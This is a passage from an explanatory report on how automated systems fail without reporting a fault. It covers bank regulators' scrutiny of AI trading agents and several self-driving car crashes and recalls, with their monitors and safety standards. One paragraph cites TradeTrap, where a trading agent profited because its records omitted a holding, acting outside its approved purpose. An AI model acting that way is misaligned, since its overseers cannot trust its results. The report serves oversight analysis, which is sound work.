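The Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, applies to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. It does not exclude AI, and the Bank of England expects each of these banks to make a senior manager responsible for model risk.

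For trading algorithms, RTS 6 is stricter than SR 26-2 because it is law. Firms must validate their algorithms every year, test them under twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months, and fix any deficiencies. They must also record who made each material software change, who approved it and when. If Two Sigma had been subject to that rule, it might still have argued that editing a parameter in a database wasn't a change to software. RTS 6 also exempts an algorithm from testing if it only recommends trades that people carry out by hand, so a drifting forecast that a portfolio manager relies on could go untested.

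### AI agents in banks

When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they planned to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The joint request was still a plan in July, as CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) notes, and there was no public sign of it by early December. The FDIC did publish a separate request about its technology examinations, and that request mentions agentic AI among the emerging threats (FedScoop, *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*).

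Meanwhile, examiners were asking in June whether banks had kill switches for AI, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October they were also asking how banks limit AI agents, audit their decisions and shut them down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

On 4 November 2026 the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI. The framework covers banks' market activities as well as lending and payments, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). It creates no new requirements.

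The OCC's framework addresses silent malfunction directly. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* explains that an AI system may run normally in the technical sense while taking harmful actions, so banks should consider circuit breakers, limits on how fast an agent can act, and ways to suspend it. Human approval is a weak control if the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to refuse. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that validating such a system once may not be enough, because an outside supplier can change the underlying model later.

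Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) quotes a principle that would help catch profitable errors. Activity outside an agent's approved purpose may count as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable". In TradeTrap, a trading agent earned more because its records were missing a holding. An examiner who looked only at returns would have passed the agent, but it would fail under this principle if its approved purpose included a limit on concentration.

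### How long each error is likely to last

The delays below are estimates based on how the controls work, for a firm that uses all of them competently.

| Error | Limits before the order | Live monitoring | Reconciliation | Attribution and validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway orders | Seconds, if an overall limit applies | Seconds for the alert, minutes for a person to act | Minutes to a day, usually too late | Too late |
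| False ledger | When repeated orders reach a limit, which may never happen | Minutes to days, if the true position looks unusual | Minutes to a day | A day or more |
| Small parameter change | Missed | Usually missed | Missed | A day if someone compares settings with the approved version, otherwise weeks to years |
| Slow drift | Missed | Usually missed | Missed | Weeks to years |

Tightening the limits wouldn't help much with the last two rows, because a limit has to leave room for the busiest legitimate day. Suppose a desk's orders usually total between $60 million and $90 million a day and its limit is $100 million. A wrong parameter that makes every order 5% too large raises the busiest day to $94.5 million, still under the limit. A limit of $92 million would catch the error only on the busiest days, and it would also block genuine orders if trading rose slightly above its usual range.

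## How does a self-driving car lose or misread what it has seen?

A self-driving car keeps records of the people and vehicles around it, but nobody else holds a correct copy to compare them with. A trading firm, by contrast, can compare its ledger with its broker's records.

A self-driving car's software works in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, scan the road many times a second. A detector picks out objects, and a classifier labels each one, for example as a vehicle, a cyclist or a pedestrian. A tracker links sightings of the same object into a track, a running record of its position, speed, type and history. A prediction program estimates where each object will go next, and a planner chooses a path and speed that avoid the predicted positions. If a prediction is wrong, the car can hit someone even though the planner worked correctly.

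Such a prediction can have several causes, which need different repairs. The software may have lost its memory of the object, so that correct earlier sightings no longer affect its decisions. It may have given the object the wrong label. Or it may have the right history and label and still draw a wrong inference about what the object will do. (A camera blinded by glare never supplies the sighting at all, a problem for the next section.)

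### How a track combines old and new sightings

A single frame shows where a pedestrian is but not how fast they are walking. Radar can directly measure speed towards or away from the car, but that helps little when someone is crossing in front of the car. Intention is even harder to judge, because a person with one foot off the kerb may be stepping out or stepping back.

The tracker gets speed by comparing frames. Each time a new frame arrives, it predicts where the object should be by now, compares the prediction with the new sighting, and corrects the track:

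predicted position = old position + old speed × time

residual = sighted position − predicted position

new position = predicted position + a × residual

new speed = old speed + b × residual / time

Suppose a pedestrian is 4.00 metres from the kerb and walking across the road at 1.5 metres per second. A tenth of a second later, the tracker predicts a distance of 4.15 metres, but the sensor measures 4.05, so the residual is −0.10 metres. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.1, the tracker corrects the position to 4.10 metres and the speed to 1.4 metres per second. These partial corrections allow for both sensor noise and the possibility that the person is slowing down. The Kalman filter, a standard method, recalculates a and b at every step from the sensor's noise and the track's uncertainty.

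A track needs several frames because each sighting is noisy. If sightings are typically off by 10 centimetres, a speed calculated from two frames a tenth of a second apart is typically off by 1.4 metres per second, almost as much as the person's walking speed of 1.5. Fitting a line through four frames, which takes 0.3 seconds, reduces the error to about 0.45 metres per second. The walking speed is then more than three times the error, so the tracker can be fairly sure that the person is moving.

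Before correcting a track, the tracker must match it to a sighting, usually by accepting only sightings close to the predicted position. If a passing van hides the pedestrian, the tracker can keep predicting for a while without a sighting, but eventually it has to delete the track. If it does this too early, it loses a person who is about to step out from behind the van, and if it waits too long, the car can brake for someone who has gone. Such a false alarm risks a collision if another car is close behind.

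### What a restarted track costs

Suppose the software starts a new track whenever an object's label changes. A new track contains one sighting and no speed, so the natural default is to treat the object as stationary. If the label changes after every third frame, no track reaches the four frames the tracker needs.

For example, a car travelling at 54 km/h (15 metres per second) might first detect a pedestrian who is 52.5 metres ahead and 4.5 metres to the side of the car's path. If the pedestrian is walking towards the path at 1.5 metres per second, they will enter it after 3 seconds, and the car will reach them half a second later.

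| | Continuous track | Track restarted at each label change |
|---|---|---|
| Car recognises the danger after | 0.3 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
| Distance left | 48 metres | 7.5 metres |
| Braking needed to stop in time | 2.3 m/s², which is gentle | 15 m/s², which is beyond ordinary tyres |
| Result if the car can brake at 7 m/s² | Stops | Hits the pedestrian at about 39 km/h |

Although every sighting is accurate to about 10 centimetres, the car with the restarted track reacts only when the pedestrian is already in its way. It travels 40.5 metres during the 2.7-second delay, more than twice the 16 metres it needs for a full stop at 7 m/s² (the speed squared, divided by twice the braking rate).

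### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
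|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
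| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The software detected the pedestrian until the crash, but its prediction program was designed to ignore all her earlier positions whenever the software changed her label. This removed the evidence that she was moving steadily sideways.

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's developers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It treated any object it couldn't identify as stationary, and as an obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path.

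The software also predicted her path wrongly. When a vehicle or bicycle label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software assumed that an object in a traffic lane would travel along it. It made this prediction at 3.9 and again at 2.5 seconds, while she was walking across. Even if the software had remembered her earlier positions, its assumption about lanes might have outweighed them.

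Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In the company's own simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before impact and avoided her. That version included both changes, so the simulation can't show how much each one contributed.

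At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 72 km/h and had 74 metres in which to stop. Even with Uber's limits on automatic braking, which capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and restricted how quickly it could build up, the car needed only about 42 metres.

When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 metres were left. The police determined that the car could brake on that road at an average of 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity, which would stop it in about 21 metres if the brakes acted instantly. Real brakes take time to act, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly. Instead, the software suppressed braking for one second, during which the car covered almost 19 metres. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. When the pause ended, the software calculated that it still couldn't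 avoid her within its limits. It was not designed to brake hard merely to soften a collision, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit her at 63 km/h.

That alert, 0.2 seconds before impact, was the first the safety driver received about the pedestrian. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Yet its label for the pedestrian changed from vehicle to unknown to bicycle within three seconds, an obvious sign that it could not reliably classify what it had detected. Simply counting the label changes could have triggered an earlier warning or made the car slow down.

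Uber was relying on the safety driver to catch such errors. According to phone records, a television programme was streaming to the driver's phone throughout the trip. The driver looked down towards the phone for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. The last glance began about 6 seconds before the impact and ended about 1 second before it. In a test under the same lighting, a police officer driving the car slowly could see a pedestrian at the roadside from 194 metres away.

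The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. The driver had completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode, and people watch less carefully when they rarely have to intervene. Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars a few months earlier, and although it could check for distraction on video, it rarely did.

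Uber's software also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo simulated what its system would have done in 20 variations of the woman's movements. The system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real figures might have been worse. But the factory system had its own sensors and software, so Uber's decision to discard the tracking history would not have affected it.

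### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and filed a copy of its report, with many passages blacked out, to a Californian regulator (Cruise, 2024).

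| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian, whom the Cruise car is tracking correctly |
| About −2 | The Cruise car's tracking becomes intermittent |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.3 | The software labels her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering because something occupies the space ahead |
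| 0 | The car hits her at 30 km/h, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Between the two stops, the car dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

The software works out where a collision has happened from the tracks it held of nearby objects just before the impact. The woman it had hit was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar could detect only one raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. Its rule for a side impact was to pull over into the outermost lane, whereas a frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop.

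The car was already in that lane, but the stored map labelled the lane's edge wrongly, so the software concluded that the car hadn't reached an acceptable place to stop. Either a correct track or a correct map label might have kept the car where it was.

The wrong label on the pedestrian, by contrast, didn't affect the pull-over, according to Exponent. After a collision, the software treats every object that isn't a motor vehicle or something similarly large as a vulnerable person, including objects it can't identify. This design is sensible because it keeps an uncertain label from weakening the response, but it can't compensate for a wrong position.

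Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, puts more weight on the car's loss of memory. The car had tracked a pedestrian until another vehicle hit her a few feet away, and then acted as if no pedestrian had been nearby. Koopman argues that, given this history, the car should at least have waited for approval from Cruise's remote staff before moving again. The staff could not intervene because the car stopped for only a twentieth of a second and was already pulling over when they connected. Exponent agrees that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

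The car also made a wrong inference before the Nissan hit her, while it was still tracking them both accurately. It had compared each one's predicted path with its own planned path and found that neither crossed it. It never compared the two predicted paths with each other, although by then they were consistent with a collision. It therefore had no reason to slow down in case she was thrown into its lane.

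Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether slowing down would have prevented the second collision. Exponent concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the first one, but also calculates that a braking command 0.78 seconds before the impact would have avoided contact completely. The Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before that point, which is a long time for a computer, so Koopman's view that the car could have stopped seems better supported. A human driver would probably have needed more than 2.1 seconds to react.

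As in Tempe, there was no fault to report, and Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. Left-side cameras showed the pedestrian's legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs after the impact but didn't label or track them.

A check meant for another purpose stopped the car. The woman's body was resisting the car's motion, and one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The software classed this difference, a kind of residual, as a fault in the car itself. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres. The check worked because it compared the wheels with each other and didn't depend on the mistaken track.

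In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software, which was running on 950 vehicles. According to the company's description, quoted by NHTSA, the defect could arise after a collision with a pedestrian lying low in the car's path.

### A Waymo car and a hidden police officer, 2026

On 8 May 2026 a Waymo robotaxi reached an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled it to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer, and the car rolled forward into another vehicle that had come out from behind a large obstruction. This account comes from Waymo's recall filing 26E087, as reported in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. A Reuters report in The Straits Times confirms that the car followed the officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer.

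The car probably labelled the signal correctly, because it had responded as it should. AutoSpies concludes that the car apparently forgot the order once the officer was out of sight. Another possibility is that the software still had the order in memory but inferred from a clear-looking intersection that the order no longer applied. The car would behave the same way in either case, but engineers would fix the first fault by storing the order longer and the second by writing a better rule for what can cancel it.

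In either case, the software would need to track the officer's order to stop as well as the officer's position. A tracker can predict that a hidden officer is still standing in the intersection, but the software also needs a rule for when the order ends. If the order lapses when the officer disappears from view, any lorry that passes between them can cancel it. If it lasts until the officer gives a new signal, the car may block the intersection long after the officer has left. A compromise would be to keep the car stopped for a set time and then ask remote staff.

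The car may also have wrongly inferred that the intersection was clear, because a large obstruction was hiding the other vehicle. Software that stores "no object detected" both for space the sensors can't see and for space they have found to be empty can't tell the two apart.

Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November. It had faced a similar problem in 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for school buses, then drove on before the buses' lights stopped flashing. The next section covers that recall and its repair.

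An earlier Waymo recall is a clearer example of wrong inference. In February 2024 the company recalled 444 vehicles because their software could wrongly predict the movement of a towed vehicle, according to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) traces the recall to two incidents in Phoenix on 11 December 2023, which caused minor damage and no injuries. A towed vehicle goes where the tow truck pulls it, whichever way it is facing, so software that predicts it will move like any other vehicle can get its path wrong even when it has tracked the vehicle perfectly.

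### When the car is wrong about its own position

A car also has to track its own position. Uber's test car used satellite positioning only to find its location when the driver switched on the automated system. After that, it mainly matched lidar readings of kerbs, buildings and other features to a stored map, and refined the result with an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and turning.

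Inertial measurements fill gaps between other readings, but their errors build up. If an accelerometer reads 0.01 m/s² too high and nothing corrects it, the car's estimated position will be off by half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute, because the error grows with the square of the time. The car therefore needs regular corrections from satellites or the map, but those corrections can also be wrong.

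A satellite position error that grows slowly is harder to reject than one that appears suddenly. Suppose the software ignores any satellite reading more than half a metre from its own estimate, and otherwise moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the reading. If tall buildings reflect the signal and the reading jumps by 10 metres, the software ignores it. If the reading drifts by 2 centimetres ten times a second, the estimate follows. After 10 seconds the estimate is 1.8 metres out, enough to put the car partly in the next lane, but the gap between the reading and the estimate has never exceeded 20 centimetres. Matching the lidar readings to the map would reveal the error, provided the software didn't give more weight to the satellite readings.

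Errors in the car's estimated heading distort the tracks of everything around it. If the estimate is one degree out, a pedestrian 60 metres ahead appears about a metre to the side of their real position. If the error is growing by one degree per second, the same pedestrian, standing still, appears to walk sideways at about a metre per second. The tracker would then wrongly predict that the pedestrian will cross, or fail to predict a real crossing.

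A map error can send a car to the wrong place even when the car has calculated its position correctly. Suppose road workers repaint a lane half a metre to the left. The buildings and signs haven't moved, so the lidar readings still match the map and the calculated position is right. But the car steers for the middle of the old lane. In a lane 3.6 metres wide, a car 2 metres wide normally has 80 centimetres on each side, and now it has only 30 on the right. The car would have to compare the stored lane with the painted lines its cameras detect, and slow down when they differ, because matching more buildings wouldn't reveal the error.

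## How are faults in self-driving cars found, and do the repairs work?

Neither the Uber car nor the Cruise car in the last section reported a fault before it hit someone. The car industry's main standard for electronic safety deals mostly with broken parts and programming mistakes, so engineers have written other standards for cars that work as designed and still cause harm. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA usually acts only after a defect has appeared on the road. Safety therefore depends heavily on what a company notices while its cars are in service and on whether its repairs work.

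### What the safety standards cover

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, starts from a list of hazards, such as brakes that don't respond. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily the driver could keep control. They combine the ratings into a safety level from A, the least demanding, to D. A robotaxi has no driver to keep control, so many of its hazards are rated closer to D.

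The three higher levels come with numerical targets for random hardware faults:

| Level | Dangerous hardware failures per hour | Faults that are harmless or that a check covers | Hidden faults in checks and backups that the car or driver would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Under 1 in 10 million | At least 90% | At least 60% |
| C | Under 1 in 10 million | At least 97% | At least 80% |
| D | Under 1 in 100 million | At least 99% | At least 90% |

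Suppose a chip without protection would fail dangerously once per million hours. A check that catches 99% of those failures leaves one per 100 million hours, which is the limit for level D. The last column covers faults that cause no harm by themselves, such as a dead backup circuit, but become dangerous when something else breaks.

In October 2025 NHTSA said Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. At an average of 20 mph, that is 100,000 hours a week, so hardware that only just met the level D target for a given hazard would fail dangerously about once every 19 years across the whole fleet. Waymo's school-bus fault, described below, led to 12 traffic citations in about seven weeks, although all the hardware was working.

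Software has no such target because it doesn't wear out. ISO 26262 instead prescribes development practices, such as tracing each piece of code to a requirement and testing it. These practices don't suit neural networks well, because reviewers can't trace an individual learned parameter to a requirement.

ISO 21448, from 2022, covers harm that occurs even though nothing has failed, such as when low sun hides a lorry from a camera or a driver predictably stops watching the road. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such harm, then improve the design or restrict where the car may drive. The hardest part is finding dangerous situations that nobody has thought of. The standard calls for tests to search for them and monitoring after release, but the company chooses how much risk is acceptable and how much testing is enough.

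ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers learned components, including the data engineers use to train and test them. Yang and Wang (2025) note in *Taming Silent Failures* that the standard emphasises how unpredictably a model can behave on inputs unlike its training data, and that it calls for monitoring throughout the vehicle's life. The standard sets no general pass mark for accuracy, so a company has to argue for itself that missing, say, one pedestrian in 10,000 frames is good enough.

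UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, requires a written argument of this kind for the whole vehicle. Koopman, who also analysed the Cruise crash, was its main author. The argument, called a safety case, is a set of claims, each backed by reasoning and evidence. One claim might be that the car always waits until a school bus has folded in the stop sign on its side. The company must also choose measurements that would show if a claim stopped being true, such as how many school buses its cars pass illegally per thousand encounters. An independent assessor checks the case, but UL 4600 doesn't specify how safe the vehicle must be.

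None of the four limits how long a fleet may misbehave before the company notices. The time limits in ISO 26262 apply to faults inside a single car, which a check must handle before they can cause harm.

### A monitor for a pedestrian detector

A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches a system in service and raises an alarm or triggers a safe response. Yang and Wang's method for building one is called FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment). Engineers first turn a vague requirement, such as "detect pedestrians reliably", into a formula:

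G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⇒ F[0, 0.1](conf > 0.8))

In the formula, G means "always" and F means "at some point in this interval". So the rule is that whenever the detector has labelled something a pedestrian and it is less than 30 metres away, the detector's confidence must exceed 0.8 within a tenth of a second. A program converts the formula into a small monitor that reads the detector's inputs and outputs and needs no access to its parameters. When the detector breaks the rule, the car can stop, switch to a simpler backup, or slow down and leave more space.

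Yang and Wang tested a similar rule in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a car with a forward camera and a standard detector, YOLOv4. The detector had to report any pedestrian within 30 metres with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 ordinary scenes, the monitor raised no false alarms. Another 100 scenes added rain, fog, low sun, or street furniture that hid part of the pedestrian. The detector failed the requirement in 31 of these without reporting a problem, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector.

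In one scene the car turned into low sun, and glare blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds. The detector missed a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor detected that a pedestrian it had been tracking had disappeared without leaving the area. At 54 km/h, a car covers 22.5 metres in 1.5 seconds, so a pedestrian 30 metres away when the glare began would be less than 8 metres away when it ended. The experiment measured whether the alarm sounded, not whether the car could then have stopped.

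In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently given the pedestrian another label, such as "statue". Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that a real pedestrian must never be given that label. The rule is useful for testing and retraining in a simulator, where the real pedestrians are already identified, but it can't run in traffic, where they aren't. A car would need other evidence, such as thermal camera images or the object's movement. The Uber software never labelled the woman its car hit as a pedestrian either, so a rule that relied on that label would not have applied to her.

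With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 99%. The rate also covers only breaches of a requirement that the researchers chose in advance.

There is even less evidence on false alarms. Yang and Wang calculate that zero false alarms in 100 scenes is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6% per scene. If a scene lasts a minute, that could mean a needless emergency stop every 28 minutes. To show that such stops happen less than once per 1,000 hours, a company would need about 3,000 hours of driving without one.

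Yang and Wang argue that a monitor would also make certification easier, because engineers could pair a network that is hard to verify with a simple monitor that meets, for example, level B. ISO 26262 lets engineers split a level D requirement between two independent parts, but if one part meets only level B, the other must meet B too. If the network can't meet any level, the monitor must meet D alone. It would also be hard to show that a monitor is independent if it relies on the network's own labels.

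### Tesla's warning system for impaired cameras

When Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone in mid-2021, it added software to its cars to detect when something such as glare or dust had impaired the cameras, and to warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether this software works (investigation EA26002).

NHTSA has identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the warning came too late or not at all. Tesla's answers to the agency then revealed more crashes in similar conditions. NHTSA found that in each of these additional crashes, Full Self-Driving (FSD) lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Only the driver could still prevent the crash, and the driver had little or no time to react.

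The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the warning software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had already been installed, though that doesn't mean it would have prevented them. It would apparently have made no difference in the other six.

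The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had kept it from identifying these crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Without a complete list of crashes in poor visibility, nobody can calculate how often the monitor misses them.

In April 2025 Tesla said that reading its cameras by "direct photon counting" eliminates the effect of glare. If this works, the monitor has less to detect, but dust and fog can still block the cameras' view.

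The monitor has to assess the cameras from their own images, whereas radar would provide separate evidence. In July 2026, NHTSA asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

In its July letter, NHTSA also asked why Tesla had changed its "FSD Degraded" alert and requested any tests of how the change affected drivers. In 2024 Tesla had switched the message from red to yellow and removed the chime. A quieter alert annoys people less, but a driver who is looking away will probably miss it.

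NHTSA also asked Tesla about the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections. It requested a list of every change since April 2023 meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, with the numbers of correct, false and missed detections. It also asked how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, the software detecting it and the driver getting an alert. Those intervals would show whether an attentive driver had a realistic chance to react.

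Drivers may not have known that they needed to be ready. NHTSA's letter quotes a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Musk was replying to a post that said FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. No outcome was public by early December, three years after the fatal crash.

### Waymo's school-bus repair

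Waymo found its school-bus fault much faster, but the repair may not have been enough.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys a release that changes how its software predicts what other road users intend |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on while the stop arm is out |
| 25 September | The first of 12 traffic citations |
| October | Engineers look into a rise in such events and find the cause |
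| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a fix on all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 driving systems |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus after a remote assistant gives it a wrong answer |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo's software includes a feature that keeps cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's recall file, this feature did not make cars move off while waiting for a school bus until the prediction method changed. With the new method, the software could classify a waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car to make room. A test that scored only the accuracy of the predictions might have missed this, because the fault was in how another part of the software used them. The fix gives waiting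 for a stopped school bus priority over moving out of the way.

Waymo found the 22 September event, which led to no citation, through field monitoring. The company later recognised it as the first known case of the fault. The fix was complete eight weeks after the event. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove roughly 16 million miles in that time. Waymo knows of no collision that the fault caused.

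People outside Waymo also found faults. NHTSA opened its first investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus while students were getting off. Given the fleet's mileage, the agency thought there had very likely been other such incidents. After Austin's school district documented 19 violations, Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at the times the district had requested and whether it planned a recall.

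NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the incident of 12 January in Austin. At about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus coming the other way. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car.

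This failure differed from the one Waymo had repaired. The car stopped and requested help, then acted on a false answer, so reordering the software's priorities would not have prevented it. A possible safeguard is to compare the assistant's answer with the car's sensor data and ask a second person if the two disagree. But the car presumably requested help because its software had low confidence, and investigators haven't yet determined why the assistant gave that answer.

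NHTSA's November 2026 query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA wants to know whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

The fix could have reduced incidents even though most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose there were 12 incidents in the eight weeks before the fix was complete and 18 in the 36 school weeks after it. Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, although the weekly rate fell by two-thirds, from 1.5 to 0.5. The fix would have helped a lot, but not enough. The real rates aren't public because NHTSA keeps the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the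 Software Fix* (2026) points out.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. This is some evidence of improvement, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and issues a ticket, which didn't happen after the first known event. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A much better test would compare the number of illegal passes per thousand encounters with a stopped bus before and after the fix. Waymo's cars record the data needed to estimate this.

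### Flooded roads and closed lanes

Some repairs keep cars away from a problem without solving it. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water that might be too deep to cross on a road with a 40 mph limit. It slowed down but kept going into the flooded road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The interim remedy uses weather controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places where fast roads are more likely to flood. It doesn't protect cars from floods that Waymo doesn't expect. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall in May. The recall covers systems going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for four years before the incident.

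Waymo's cars also kept entering closed freeway lanes after two rounds of repairs. In April 2026, six cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had better information about closures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway, or both.

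Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began installing new software on 16 June. The software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports eight more events involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo says none of the 11 caused a collision or an injury.

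The second closed-lane recall, in November, had no software remedy at first, only the nationwide halt to freeway driving. The halt is effective while it lasts, but it also keeps driverless cars from encountering the situations that a new fix has to handle. Tests on closed tracks and in simulation can partly make up for this, though the June software had presumably passed tests too.

In the school-bus case, and perhaps on the freeways, two reasonable aims conflicted and the software put the wrong one first. Engineers can correct the order for one pair of aims without learning anything about the next pair. A runtime monitor with a simple rule, such as never passing an extended stop arm, would catch some of these mistakes whatever their cause. But the rule would need exceptions, such as when a police officer waves the car past, and engineers could get the priority wrong in each one.

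### Comparisons with human drivers

Waymo says its cars perform better than comparable human benchmarks and greatly reduce crashes that cause injuries, according to The Straits Times. TecnoAndroid repeats a company figure that the cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

Analysts compare the crashes per mile of self-driving cars and human drivers, ideally in the same cities and on the same kinds of road. Serious crashes are the best basis because people often don't report minor ones, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo's fleet had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, enough to measure serious crashes reasonably well. If the comparison is fair, a reduction of 95% is far too large to be luck, and it matters more to the public than any single fault described here.

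Deaths are harder to compare because they are rarer. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive about 250 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower.

A good crash rate is also little evidence about a particular fault. The school-bus fault caused no collisions, so it didn't affect Waymo's crash rate, even while cars were driving past children. Human drivers pass stopped buses too, as five did in Austin that morning. Waymo's safety board considered how often people do this before deciding on the recall. That comparison helps in judging how serious the fault was, but not whether the repair worked.

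An average over many years also doesn't reveal a recent change. Suppose a fleet has had 200 injury crashes in 200 million miles, or 1 per million, and human drivers average 5 per million. A new release then doubles the fleet's rate, and the cars drive 16 million miles before anyone reacts. The fleet's overall average would rise only to about 1.07 per million, still well below the human rate.

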